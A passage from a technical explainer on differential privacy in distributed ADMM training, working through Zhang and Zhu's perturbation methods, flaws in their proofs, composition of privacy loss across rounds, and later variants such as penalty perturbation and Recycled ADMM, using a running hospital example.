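ε̂ = ε − 2 ln(1 + κ), with κ = MC / (n(ρ + 2ηdᵢ))

Here M is the largest value that the second derivative of φ can take (¼ for logistic regression), and dᵢ is the number of neighbours. The proof below explains what the deducted part is for.

Next, the hospital draws a random vector r with probability density proportional to e^(−ζ‖r‖). In practice, it picks a direction at random and then draws the length from a gamma distribution. With v features, the average length is v/ζ, so a smaller ζ means more noise. The hospital adds a scaled version of r to its dual variable,

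λ̃ᵢ = λᵢ(t) + (C/2n) r

and uses the result in the local minimisation:

wᵢ(t+1) = the w that minimises Lᵢ(w) + 2λ̃ᵢ·w + (Δ/2)‖w‖² + η Σⱼ ‖w − ½(wᵢ(t) + wⱼ(t))‖²

The term with Δ appears only when ε is so small that ε̂ would otherwise be zero or negative. The hospital then chooses Δ large enough to reduce the deduction to ε/2, and uses the remaining ε/2 for the noise.

Finally, the hospital broadcasts wᵢ(t+1), and everyone updates their duals as before. The update starts from λᵢ(t), not from λ̃ᵢ, so the hospital discards r after one use. The noise still reaches later duals, because the broadcast models contain it.

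In the example with average stays, hospital 1 has 100 patients whose stays average 2 days, and without noise it would first broadcast 1. Suppose C = 1 and the hospital draws r = 10. The perturbed dual is 0 + 10/200 = 0.05, so the hospital's minimisation gives ½ × (2 − 2 × 0.05 + 0) = 0.95, which it broadcasts.

### Objective perturbation, repeated every round

Multiplying out 2λ̃ᵢ·w gives 2λᵢ(t)·w + (C/n) r·w, so the noise tilts the function the hospital minimises and moves its lowest point. This technique was used before ADMM adopted it. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, call it objective perturbation and apply it to a single trusted data holder who trains one classifier and publishes it. Zhang and Zhu apply it in every round, with ADMM's dual and penalty terms as part of the objective.

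Chaudhuri and colleagues compare it with output perturbation, in which the data holder trains normally and adds noise to the finished weights. They prove that replacing one record can move the finished weights by at most 2/(nΛ), where n is the number of records and Λ is the strength of the regulariser. With 100 records and Λ = 0.01, the bound is 2, and the noise has to mask a shift of that size in any direction. The bound is this large because it assumes that only the regulariser limits how far the weights move.

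When the records determine a weight firmly, the loss curves steeply in that direction, so tilting the objective barely moves its lowest point. The noise therefore mostly affects directions that the data barely constrain. Chaudhuri and colleagues found objective perturbation generally more accurate than output perturbation in tests on real data.

In exchange, the loss has to be smoother. Output perturbation needs it to have a slope everywhere, while the proof for objective perturbation also uses its curvature. This rules out the standard loss of support vector machines, which has a kink. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest replacing the kink with a smooth bend of half-width h. One such loss has M = 3/(4h), so making the bend narrower increases the deduction from the budget.

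### What an observer can compute

Setting the slope of the perturbed objective to zero and rearranging, with w for the new model, gives

Σₖ yₖφ′(yₖ w·xₖ)xₖ + r = −(n/C) [ρ∇R(w) + 2λᵢ(t) + (Δ + 2ηdᵢ)w − η Σⱼ (wᵢ(t) + wⱼ(t))]

An observer who has followed the broadcasts can still compute the whole right-hand side, but now gets the sum of the records' gradients plus r instead of the exact gradient.

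In the example, the observer hears 0.95 and calculates that the right-hand side is −95. This is the sum of 100 × (0.95 − 2) and the noise, 10, but the observer can't separate the two. Ignoring the noise, the observer would estimate the average stay as 0.95 + 95/100 = 1.9 days, an error of 0.1. Replacing one patient could change the average by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues write out the equation for a better-informed observer, who knows every record at the hospital except one. This observer can subtract the known gradients, leaving r plus the gradient of the unknown record, which points along that patient's feature vector and has a length of at most 1. With 105 features and ζ = ½, the noise has an average length of 210. The observer therefore learns very little about the patient from a single round, but gets another noisy reading from every further round.

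In the more familiar method of noisy gradient descent, a participant computes the gradient at a model that everyone already knows and then adds noise to it. This method instead uses the gradient at the new model, which depends on the noise r. If r pushes the model towards misclassifying a patient, that patient's gradient grows. The noise and the gradient are therefore not independent, so the proof can't treat r as noise added to a fixed vector.

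For the average stays, this makes no practical difference. The squared loss has the same curvature whatever the data, so the first broadcast is exactly 1 − r/200, and noise in the dual has the same effect as noise on the model. For logistic regression, the curvature depends on the records, so the proof has to account for that dependence.

### The one-round proof

Zhang and Zhu call their guarantee dynamic differential privacy. It applies to each round's broadcast separately. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, the probability density of broadcasting a model w under D is at most e^ε times its density under D′, where ε is that round's value. Privacy losses from successive rounds add up.

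The argument holds all earlier broadcasts fixed. The dual and the midpoints depend only on those broadcasts, so they are the same whether the hospital has D or D′, and only the sum over records differs.

The proof starts by matching models with noise vectors. For a given r, the objective is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped without flat stretches, so it has exactly one lowest point. Conversely, the equation above gives exactly one r for any model w, and because the objective is convex, the zero slope at w guarantees that w is the minimum. Each model therefore corresponds to one noise vector under D and one under D′. This step assumes that the objective has a slope everywhere and that the hospital solves its minimisation exactly. It also needs convexity, because a non-convex objective can have several points of zero slope, so one noise vector could match several models.

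Zhang and Zhu assume more convexity here than they need. They require the loss φ to be strictly convex and the regulariser R to be strongly convex, but the penalty term already adds curvature of 2ηdᵢ in every direction. It would be enough for φ and R to be convex, though the guaranteed curvature in the formula for κ would then be smaller.

Now take one model w and compare the two noise vectors behind it, r under D and r′ under D′. Everything in the equation cancels except the record that differs:

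r′ − r = yφ′(y w·x)x − y′φ′(y′ w·x′)x′

Each of the two terms has length at most 1, because Zhang and Zhu assume that the slope of φ never exceeds 1 and that no feature vector is longer than 1. The noise vectors are therefore at most 2 apart. Since the density of the noise falls by a factor of e^ζ per unit of length, the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(2ζ), which equals e^ε̂ when ζ = ε̂/2.

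What remains is the conversion from densities of noise to densities of models. Where a small change in the model corresponds to a large change in the noise, many noise vectors lead to a small region of models, and the density of models is higher there. The factor is the determinant of the matrix of curvatures

H = Σₖ φ″(yₖ w·xₖ) xₖxₖᵀ + (n/C)(ρ∇²R(w) + (Δ + 2ηdᵢ)I)

where I is the identity matrix. Replacing a record changes H to H′. Each record adds curvature in only one direction, that of its feature vector, so H′ − H has rank at most two: one record's direction goes out and another's comes in. However many features the model has, the ratio of determinants is therefore a product of just two factors,

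det H′ / det H = (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ measure the change in curvature relative to H. The change itself is limited by M, the largest curvature of φ. The regulariser and the penalty term guarantee that H has curvature of at least (n/C)(ρ + 2ηdᵢ) in every direction, even when Δ = 0. Together these give |e₁| + |e₂| ≤ 2κ, so the ratio is at most (1 + κ)². This is the amount 2 ln(1 + κ) that the hospital deducted from its budget at the start. The two parts add up to ε.

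ADMM's penalty term makes the deduction small. For logistic regression with 100 records, C = 1, ρ = 0.01, one neighbour and η = ½, κ is about 0.0025 and the deduction is 0.005. A single data holder with the same regulariser but no penalty term would have κ = 0.25 and a deduction of 0.45.

### An inverted determinant

The proofs published by Zhang and Zhu and by Chaudhuri and colleagues contain an error at the last step. To get the density of models, both divide the density of the noise by the determinant of H, when they should multiply by it. Zhang and colleagues call this a "critical mistake" in a footnote.

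Zhang and colleagues are right about the formula, as we can see from a hospital with one record, one weight and one neighbour. Suppose the record has x = 1 and y = +1, with C = 1, η = ½, no regulariser, and all starting values at zero. The condition for the minimum is then r = 1/(1 + e^w) − w. The model w = 0 comes from r = 0.5, and around this point r changes 1.25 times as fast as w. If the record had x = 0 instead, the condition would be r = −w, so the same model would come from r = 0, and r would change exactly as fast as w.

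For this example, κ = 0.25. A budget of ε = 1 leaves ε̂ = 0.554 and gives ζ = 0.277. The noise density at 0.5 is 0.871 times the density at 0. Multiplying this factor by 1.25 gives 1.09, the true ratio of the two model densities. The earlier proofs divide by 1.25 instead, which gives 0.70. Both values are well within the permitted range, from 0.37 to 2.72.

The correct ratio contains det H / det H′, while the earlier proofs bound det H′ / det H. Both ratios are at most (1 + κ)², because D and D′ are any two neighbouring datasets and H′ has the same guaranteed curvature as H, so swapping D and D′ turns one bound into the other. The theorem therefore holds with the same ε, and the noise doesn't have to change.

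A different calculation confirms this and gives a tighter bound. Let H₀ be the matrix without the record that differs. Putting a record back multiplies the determinant by a factor between 1 and 1 + κ, because it can only add curvature, and only in one direction. The determinants for D and D′ therefore differ by a factor of at most 1 + κ, rather than (1 + κ)². The hospital could deduct ln(1 + κ), half the original amount. The one-record example shows that this bound can't be improved, since the ratio there is exactly 1.25.

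In their own proof, Zhang and colleagues instead correct the inverted determinant and bound its ratio by 1/(1 − κ)². Their correction is valid, but it requires an extra condition, which amounts to κ < ½, that the symmetry argument doesn't need. It also makes the bound looser. After they simplify the result further, their deduction is about 1.4 times that of Zhang and Zhu when κ is small and the regulariser is weak.

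Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed objective perturbation in 2008, and their later paper with Sarwate had already corrected an error in the original argument.

### Half the noise the proof requires

A discrepancy in Zhang and Zhu's preprint matters more to anyone implementing the method. The algorithm listing sets ζ = ε̂, but the proof sets ζ = ε̂/2 because the two noise vectors can be 2 apart. The listing therefore produces noise half as long as the proof requires.

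With ζ = ε̂, the noise can contribute a factor of e^(2ε̂), so the argument supports only a guarantee of ε + ε̂. For the hospital with 100 records and ε = 1, that guarantee is 1.995, which means the observer's odds could shift by a factor of 7.4 instead of the 2.7 the hospital promised.

The missing factor of ½ in the preprint's listing looks like a writing error, since Zhang and Zhu use noise with ζ = ε̂/2 when they analyse accuracy in the appendix. Chaudhuri and colleagues have a similar inconsistency. They give the rate as ε when they introduce the method, but as half the remaining budget in their listing, which agrees with their proof. Software that follows the preprint's listing needs to restore the factor of ½, or its stated ε will be too small by a factor of almost two.

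### Noise on the model instead

Zhang and Zhu propose an alternative called primal variable perturbation. The hospital solves its local problem without noise, then adds a random vector to the resulting model and broadcasts the sum.

The proof is shorter. Replacing one record changes the slope of the objective by at most 2C/n at any point. The objective has curvature of at least ρ, so its minimum can move by at most

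(2C/n) / ρ = 2C/(ρn)

This is the sensitivity, and noise with ζ = ρnε/(2C) is large enough for it. The hospital adds the noise after the minimisation, so the proof involves no conversion between densities and no determinant, and φ does not need a second derivative.

The sensitivity seems unnecessarily large because it leaves out the penalty term. With that term, the curvature is ρ + 2ηdᵢ. For ρ = 0.1, η = ½ and one neighbour, using the full curvature would divide the sensitivity by eleven. The smaller value is correct for a single round taken alone.

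The one-round proof isn't enough for the algorithm as Zhang and Zhu designed it, because each hospital carries values from one round to the next. To keep the noise from disturbing its own training, the hospital uses its noise-free model in the next minimisation and subtracts its previous noise. The observer has seen neither that model nor that noise, and both still depend on the patients' data once the broadcasts are fixed. The next model therefore depends on the data directly, through the minimisation, and also through the carried-over model and noise.

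In the average-stay example, replacing one patient at hospital 1 can change the first model by 0.05. In the second round, the direct effect is again 0.05, and the model and noise carried over add 0.025, for a total of 0.075. The total reaches 0.0875 in the third round and approaches 0.1, double the one-round figure. In general, it approaches 2C/(ρn), exactly the bound that Zhang and Zhu use. Their noise is sufficient, but their proof doesn't give the reason because it treats the carried-over values as fixed. A hospital that used its own noisy broadcast in the next round could work with the smaller one-round sensitivity, but this would feed the noise back into its training.

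With dual variable perturbation, the question doesn't arise. The hospital broadcasts the same model that it uses in the next round.

### How many records each method needs

Zhang and Zhu also ask how large n must be for a classifier to come within a margin a of the expected loss of some reference classifier w⁰. Without privacy, the required number grows as C‖w⁰‖² ln(1/q)/a², where q is the accepted probability of failure. Noise adds further requirements, and n has to satisfy the largest of them. The main ones are

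dual: ‖w⁰‖ v ln(v/q) / (aε)

primal: Cηdᵢ ‖w⁰‖³ v ln(v/q) / (a²ε)

each up to an unknown constant. Halving the margin a doubles the requirement for noise in the dual and quadruples it for noise on the model. A reference classifier with weights twice as large, which Zhang and Zhu associate with harder problems, doubles the dual requirement and multiplies the primal one by eight. They conclude that noise in the dual is preferable for difficult problems.

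These formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because both give a sufficient number of records, which may be more than necessary, and their unknown constants may differ. The analysis also replaces the real algorithm with a simpler one, in which each hospital keeps reusing the noise vector from round t for the rest of the run. The bound describes the model that this simpler algorithm would converge to. A separate term, for which Zhang and Zhu give no formula, covers the distance between that model and the one the hospital has in round t.

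### The experiment on income data

Zhang and Zhu tested both methods on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records with attributes such as age, education and occupation. They used logistic regression to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and ran the methods for about 100 rounds with values of ε between 0.01 and 1 per round.

They tuned each method separately, choosing the regulariser that gave the lowest loss at ε = 0.3:

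| | No noise | Noise in the dual | Noise on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²·⁵ | 10⁻¹ |
| C | 1750 | 1750 | 146 |

The sensitivity bound explains why the settings for primal and dual perturbation are so far apart. Primal perturbation adds noise to the model in proportion to C/ρ, and the dual settings would have made that noise about 380 times larger. To keep the noise tolerable, primal perturbation needed a much stronger regulariser and a lower weight on the data.

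During training, the loss fluctuated less with noise in the dual than in the primal variable. Zhang and Zhu fitted curves to the loss that remained because of privacy: 0.2e^(−25ε) for the dual method and 20e^(−20ε) for the primal method. At ε = 0.1, these give 0.016 and 2.7. At ε = 0.5, both are below 0.001. The scale of these numbers is hard to interpret because the preprint defines the loss with the factor C, which was twelve times larger for the dual method. The share of wrong predictions, which isn't defined with C, was lower with noise in the dual after 100 rounds for most values of ε.

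Zhang and Zhu contradict themselves about which method performed better. They state in the abstract and conclusion that dual perturbation outperforms primal perturbation, but write in their list of contributions that the experiments show the opposite. The results support both claims, since dual perturbation had the lower error rate after 100 rounds and primal perturbation had a slightly lower loss in the final output.

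However, the final output is a poor basis for comparison, because Zhang and Zhu switch the primal algorithm to dual perturbation in its last round to make the final classifier more accurate. The slightly better result therefore came from combining the two methods. In the rounds where the methods differ, the evidence, from one dataset and one type of model, favours dual perturbation.

They also use the fitted curves to look for an "optimal" ε by weighing the loss against a formula for the value of privacy. With their weights, the optimal ε for dual perturbation is about 0.14 per round. The weights are free choices, not based on any measured harm to the people in the data, and different weights would give a different ε.

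The privacy guarantee does not cover the preparation of the data. Zhang and Zhu scaled each attribute by its largest value in the dataset and replaced categories, such as native country, with how often they occur. Both steps make each person's processed record depend on other people's records. For example, removing the person with the highest value of an attribute changes the scaled value for everyone else, but the proof allows only one record to change. Hospitals could avoid the scaling problem by agreeing on fixed ranges, such as 0 to 120 years for age, before they look at their records. Choosing ρ by testing it on the data also uses the records again, and Chaudhuri and colleagues developed a separate private procedure for making that choice.

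## Why protecting each round does not protect the whole training run

Zhang and Zhu's guarantee for dual variable perturbation is dynamic differential privacy, which limits what an observer can learn from one broadcast. At ε = 0.3, a single broadcast can shift the odds between two candidate records by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. But a hospital may send 100 broadcasts computed from the same records, and the definition sets no limit on what they reveal together.

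Zhang and Zhu's inequality compares the probabilities of a single round's model under two datasets, but an adversary who sees the output of every round can compare the probabilities of the whole sequence of models. The inequality therefore doesn't support their conclusion that such an adversary can't extract additional information from the intermediate models. This gap is easy to overlook because they do assume that the adversary sees every round's output.

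### How privacy losses add up

The probability of a sequence of broadcasts is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The one-round proof holds all earlier broadcasts fixed, so it applies to each of these probabilities. Replacing one record changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the product over T rounds by a factor of at most e^(Tε). This adding up of ε across rounds is called basic composition.

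Zhang and Zhu tuned their algorithms at ε = 0.3 per round. Adding this up over 100 rounds gives a total ε of 30, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about ten trillion.

Simple addition assumes that every round shifts the odds as far as possible in the same direction. In fact the shifts partly cancel, because the noise sometimes favours the wrong record. Advanced composition uses this. If we accept a small failure probability δ, T rounds of ε each satisfy (ε′,δ)-differential privacy with

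ε′ = ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e^ε − 1)

The first term covers random fluctuations, which grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. The second covers the steady drift towards the true record. For ε = 0.3, T = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the terms are 14.4 and 10.5, so the total is about 25.

Rényi composition keeps more information about each round than a single worst case. For a number α greater than 1, called the order, it measures the difference between the output distributions p and p′ under the two datasets as

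D_α = ln(E[(p/p′)^α]) / (α − 1)

where E is the average over outputs drawn from p′. Bounds on D_α add up over the rounds, and a total R converts back to ε′ = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). A round with guarantee ε contributes at most αε²/2, so 100 rounds at 0.3 give 4.5α + 11.5/(α − 1). The best choice of order, about 2.6, brings the total down to 18.9.

| ε per round | Rounds | Basic | Advanced, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Rényi, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
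|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 24.9 | 18.9 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 1,000 | 30 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The refined methods help most when there are many rounds, each with a small ε. For ten rounds at ε = 0.3, simple addition gives the lowest total ε. None of the three methods gives a useful guarantee for 100 rounds at ε = 0.3.

To keep the total ε at 1 over 100 rounds, a hospital could use 0.01 per round under simple addition or about 0.02 under Rényi composition. With 105 features, the noise would have an average length of about 10,000 at ε = 0.02, compared with 700 at ε = 0.3. These figures do not account for the part of ε reserved for the determinant in the proof. In the earlier example with 100 records, that part was 0.005 per round, a quarter of 0.02.

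### Averaging out the noise

A large total doesn't prove that anyone can recover a record, because the theorems only give upper limits. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses the whole run. The observer is again someone who knows every record at a hospital except one, along with the penalty parameters and the step size of the dual update. As before, each round leaves this observer with the noise plus the missing record's gradient:

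reading(t) = r(t) + yφ′(y w(t)·x) x

Here x and y are the features and label of the missing record. The gradient points along x in every round, while the noise r(t) has an average of zero. By averaging the readings over many rounds, the observer therefore removes the noise and recovers x up to a scaling factor. For logistic regression, φ′ is always negative, so the contributions from different rounds never cancel.

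Zhang and colleagues write that this works "over a large number of iterations" but don't say how many. The estimate below is ours.

With v features, each entry of the noise has a standard deviation of √(v + 1)/ζ. For v = 105 and ζ = 0.15, which corresponds to ε = 0.3 without the deduction, this is about 69. An observer who only wants to decide between two candidate records has to detect the difference between their gradients, which is at most 2. Averaging T readings divides the noise by √T, so the noise shrinks to 2 after about 1,200 rounds.

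At that point, the observer picks the right candidate about 69% of the time. After 100 rounds, the observer is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. Reaching 95% would take nearly 13,000 rounds. These figures favour the observer because they assume a gradient distance of 2, which requires the model to be badly wrong about both candidates. For a logistic model with all weights at zero, the distance is at most 1, so the observer needs at least four times as many rounds.

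Recovering the features from scratch is much harder. The observer has to average out the noise in all 105 directions. The noise has a total length of about 700, while the gradient's length is at most 1, so even after about 500,000 rounds the remaining error would be as large as the gradient. The attack in the appendix works as the number of rounds grows without bound, but it poses little threat to a run of 100 rounds with this much noise.

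The composition bounds are so much larger because they allow for noise that points exactly along the difference between the two candidates, which almost never happens in 105 dimensions. A round could shift the log odds by 0.3, but the typical shift is about 0.03. Because the shifts partly cancel, the typical total over 100 rounds is about 0.3, compared with the bound of 30 from simple addition.

This calculation leaves out the determinant, the other part of the one-round proof. The determinant doesn't affect the averaging attack, but an observer who compares the full probabilities of the broadcasts under each candidate can use it. It changes the odds by a factor of at most 1 + κ per round. In the example with 100 records, κ is 0.0025, which is small compared with the typical shift of 0.03, and the observer could need as few as about 1,000 rounds instead of about 1,200. For a hospital with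 8,000 records, one neighbour, η = 1 and the data weight C = 1,750 that Zhang and Zhu used, κ is about 0.027. The determinant could then matter almost as much as the noise, and the observer could need as few as about 300 rounds.

With the smaller κ, the same approximation gives a total ε of about 1.2 over 100 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 18.9 from Rényi composition. This is an estimate, not a proof, but it suggests that much of the reported privacy loss comes from the accounting method rather than an actual leak.

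That conclusion doesn't hold for every hospital. With 10 features instead of 105, the same ε needs much less noise, and the observer reaches 69% after about 120 rounds. Patients with many records are also less protected, because forty records from one patient can shift the sum of gradients by up to 80, more than the noise of 69 in a single round.

### A bound for the whole run

Zhang and colleagues replace the round-by-round definition with one that covers everything the participants broadcast during T rounds. Two datasets for the whole network may differ in one record, and the probabilities of any set of broadcast sequences may differ by a factor of at most e^β. (An observer with a narrower view of the network may learn less.)

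They prove this guarantee for a variant of dual variable perturbation called penalty perturbation. In each round, hospital i draws a noise vector s with density proportional to e^(−τ‖s‖) and puts it inside the penalty term:

ηᵢ Σⱼ ‖w + s − ½(wᵢ(t) + wⱼ(t))‖²

Multiplying out the square shows that this has the same effect as adding ηᵢdᵢs to the dual variable. With a constant penalty, the method is Zhang and Zhu's dual variable perturbation with a different scale for the noise. The new element is that each hospital may choose its own penalty and raise it from round to round. The total loss is then at most

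β = the largest value, over all hospitals i, of Σₜ C(1.4M + τᵢ(t)) / (ηᵢ(t) dᵢ nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of records at hospital i and the sum runs over the rounds. The part with τ comes from the noise and the part with 1.4M from the determinant. The bound takes the largest value and not the sum over hospitals because the differing record belongs to only one of them. Small participants therefore determine the result. If a clinic with 100 records uses the same settings and has as many neighbours as a hospital with 10,000, its loss is 100 times as large.

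The penalty η is in the denominator, so raising it lowers the loss. The average-stay example shows why. Hospital 1's new model is now

w₁ = (own average − 2 × own dual + 2η × (midpoint − s)) / (1 + 2η)

At η = ½, replacing one of the 100 patients moves the model by at most 0.05, and the noise moves it by s/2. At η = 2, replacing a patient moves the model by at most 0.02, and the noise moves it by 0.8s. The noise is now four times as large relative to the patient's effect, but it moves the model only 60% further than before. The noise never moves the model by more than s, however large η becomes.

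The hospital can then reduce s itself by raising τ. If τ grows more slowly than η, the noise in the dual still increases, so each round leaks less private information than the one before. The noise also disturbs the model less.

Raising the penalties slows learning. In the example, the first noise-free model would be 0.4 at η = 2 instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for convex losses when the penalties stay bounded, never fall, and are never below the step size of the dual update. The minimum speed of convergence they derive falls as the penalties rise. If τ stays fixed and the penalty grows by 4% per round, 100 rounds lose only as much privacy as 25 or 26 rounds at the starting penalty. A hospital couldn't continue such a schedule indefinitely, because its model would eventually stop responding to its data.

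Zhang and colleagues compared penalty perturbation with dual variable perturbation on the Adult income data, with ten runs per setting. With suitable growth rates for η and τ, penalty perturbation had a lower average loss and a lower privacy bound. It kept its advantage in networks of 100 participants, whether the records were spread evenly or unevenly. They plot the results but don't quantify the improvement.

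The improvement requires suitable growth rates. Zhang, Khalili and Liu (2019) later conceded in *Recycled ADMM* that it depends heavily on the choice of penalties and isn't guaranteed. As with choosing ρ, testing several schedules on the records causes additional privacy loss, which β doesn't include.

### Does a secret penalty help?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that if each hospital keeps its penalties secret, it is "impossible for the attacker to infer the unknown data". They offer no proof, and the bound β is the same whether or not the observer knows the penalties.

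The two-hospital example without noise contradicts the claim. Near convergence, both models are close to 4, so the penalty term has almost no slope and its strength no longer matters. The condition for hospital 1's minimum reduces to

4 − own average + 2 × (−1) = 0

which gives an average stay of 2 days. The observer can compute the dual, −1, from the broadcasts and the step size of the dual update, and never needs the penalty.

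Noise keeps the models moving, but the observer can average this condition over many rounds. As long as the models fluctuate around a stable value, the disagreements between neighbours average out to zero. If the penalty is constant, their contribution to the condition does too. The noise also averages out, which leaves the missing record's average gradient expressed in quantities the observer knows. The same argument works for a penalty that grows and then levels off, as the convergence proof requires.

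Keeping the penalties secret may still slow the attack in a short run, when the models are far from settled. But in the comparison on the Adult data, every participant used the same penalty schedule, so a curious participant could work out a neighbour's penalty from its own settings. Zhang and colleagues report similar results when the schedules differ, so hospitals could choose them separately, but the privacy guarantee would still have to come from the noise.

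### Rounds that do not touch the data

Another way to reduce the total privacy loss is to use the records in fewer rounds. *Recycled ADMM* (Zhang, Khalili and Liu, 2018) keeps the ordinary noisy minimisation in odd rounds and replaces it in even rounds with a calculation from results that are already public.

After an odd round, the sum of the hospital's gradient and noise, which we can write as G, is effectively public. The hospital uses G in the next round to approximate its loss around the current model, with μ again setting the curvature of the approximation. The even update is

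new wᵢ = wᵢ − (G + 2λᵢ + η Σⱼ (wᵢ − wⱼ)) / (2ηdᵢ + μ)

The dual stays unchanged in even rounds. Every term on the right-hand side is either a protocol setting or can be computed from earlier broadcasts, so the new model causes no additional privacy loss, by the post-processing property. The hospital also avoids solving a minimisation problem.

In the average-stay example, hospital 1 broadcasts 0.95 in the first round, after drawing noise of r = 10. Suppose hospital 2 broadcasts 3. From these numbers, anyone can compute G = −0.95 and a dual of −0.5125 for hospital 1. With η = ½ and μ = 1, the even update gives

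0.95 + (0.95 + 1.025 + 1.025)/2 = 2.45

An eavesdropper can predict this value before hospital 1 sends it. Without noise, the update would give 2.5, the same as the ordinary second round, because the squared loss in this example has a curvature of 1. For other losses, the even update is only an approximation.

The hospital must reuse the noisy gradient. If it used its exact gradient, −1.05, it would broadcast 2.5, and an eavesdropper could work out that the average stay is 2 days.

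If every odd round has the same privacy loss, a run of 100 rounds incurs that loss only 50 times. At ε = 0.3 per odd round, simple addition gives a total of 15 instead of 30. The hospital can instead keep the total at 30 and halve the noise. Under Rényi composition, the noise needed for a fixed total grows with the square root of the number of noisy rounds, so halving that number reduces the noise by only about 30%. The averaging attack also gets only half as many new readings, because the even broadcasts give the observer no new information.

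The approximation can make the average loss rise in even rounds, but the odd rounds correct this. In tests without noise, Zhang and colleagues found that the models from odd rounds converged about as fast as those in ordinary ADMM. A larger μ reduced the swings between odd and even rounds but slowed convergence. Their proof covers convex losses whose gradients don't change too abruptly, and its conditions hold when μ is large enough.

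Zhang and colleagues again used the Adult data and ten runs per setting for the private comparison, and adjusted the noise so that all methods had nearly the same bound on total privacy loss. Recycled ADMM had a lower average training loss than both dual variable perturbation and penalty perturbation, and the improvement was larger when the privacy budget was smaller. In the longer version of the work, they trained on 40,000 records, tested on 5,223, and also combined recycling with a penalty that grew by 4% in each odd round. Of the four methods, this combination had the lowest training loss and the lowest error rate on new records. They again plot the gains without stating their size.

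The experiments don't include ordinary noisy ADMM stopped after half as many rounds. That version would use the records equally often and could have the same lower noise. Without this comparison, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the even updates and how much from using the records less often.

The total loss can also remain high in absolute terms. Suppose five participants have 8,000 records each, with C = 1,750, η = 1, and the stronger of the two noise levels that the longer version uses to test the growing penalty. Each odd-numbered round of the fixed-penalty method then adds up to 0.51 to the loss for a participant with one neighbour, 0.44 from the noise and 0.07 from the determinant. After 20 odd-numbered rounds, the total can reach about 10, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of more than 20,000.

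Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be fairly large and suggest two tighter accounting methods, the moments accountant and zero-concentrated differential privacy. Both are closely related to Rényi composition, but applying Rényi composition to the per-round figure of 0.51 doesn't help, because it gives a total of about 14 for the same twenty rounds. A lower total would require analyzing the noise distribution itself or using a different kind of noise.

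## What the noise costs in accuracy, and whether placing it elsewhere costs less

Gaussian noise lowers the total considerably. Suppose a hospital sums its records' gradients at a model everyone already knows and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the sum. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most 2, so T rounds contribute 2Tα/σ² to the Rényi total of order α. For a total ε of 1 over 100 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁵, σ must be about 98. With 105 features, the noise has a length of about 1,000, a tenth of the length of Zhang and Zhu's noise at the same total.

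The difference comes from the number of parameters. The length of Zhang and Zhu's noise grows in proportion to that number, while the length of Gaussian noise grows only with its square root. But the sum of n records' gradients has length at most n, however many parameters the model has. Noise of length 1,000 is therefore at least ten times as long as the summed gradients of a clinic with 100 records, while a hospital with 10,000 records may be able to tolerate it.

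### More rounds, more noise

In the example with average stays, suppose both hospitals have 100 patients and add Gaussian noise to their duals, with a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If they spread this budget over T rounds, the noise in each round is equivalent to an error of 0.49√T days in a hospital's average stay.

After 5 rounds, hospital 1's model would be 3.81 without noise, close to the correct answer of 4, and the noise adds a typical error of 0.63 days. After 100 rounds, the model would be almost exactly 4 without noise, but the typical error from noise is 2.8 days. Each round adds new noise, so the model keeps fluctuating. The hospitals would do best to stop after about five rounds.

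Participants can also average all the models they have broadcast, without any further loss of privacy. The noise then largely cancels, and the error is about 0.35 days after 100 rounds. Running for longer doesn't reduce the error, because each additional round requires extra noise, which offsets the gain from averaging.

A trusted curator with all 200 records could publish the average stay with an error of 0.24 days at the same ε. One patient has half as much influence on the pooled average as on a single hospital's. With N equally large hospitals, adding noise locally makes the error √N times as large as the curator's, or 10 times as large for 100 hospitals. Liu, Johansson and Shi (2024), in *Distributed empirical risk minimization with differential privacy*, likewise attribute the low accuracy of private distributed training to the small size of local datasets.

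Their remedy is to let only a random fraction of the participants compute a gradient in each round. They use dual averaging, a gradient method, rather than ADMM. According to their theorem, the required noise is proportional to this fraction, so activating one participant in ten makes it ten times smaller. The full reduction depends on observers not knowing who was active. Against an eavesdropper who can see which hospitals are transmitting, the noise can only be about three times smaller.

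### Exact convergence rules out a finite total

Better algorithms can lower the remaining error but can't remove it while preserving differential privacy. Suppose changing one patient's stay at hospital 1 would move the best joint answer from 4 to 4.05. If the broadcast models converge to the exact answer, an observer can wait until they are almost certainly within 0.02 of it and then tell which of the two datasets the hospitals have. The probability that the models are within 0.02 of 4 approaches 1 under the first dataset and 0 under the second. In the limit, differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for every finite ε and every δ below 1.

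This argument holds for any type of noise, wherever the hospitals add it. It requires only that two neighbouring datasets have different best models, that an observer sees the models as they converge, and that ε covers the whole run. A per-round guarantee is compatible with exact convergence, because the total ε can then grow without limit. Noise that fades to zero has the same problem, because the late rounds reveal more and more as the models settle.

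### Linearising the local problem

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *DP-ADMM*, replace the exact local minimisation with a single step, the quadratic shortcut taken from the participant's last noisy model. Participants communicate with a server that holds the global model g, and each computes

new wᵢ = (μₜwᵢ + ηg − λᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ)) / (η + μₜ)

where μₜ is the curvature of the approximation in round t. It then adds Gaussian noise to each entry of the new model, with standard deviation

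σₜ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε(η + μₜ))

for a loss whose gradient per record has length at most 1. The algorithm raises μₜ from round to round, so the steps become smaller and σₜ falls.

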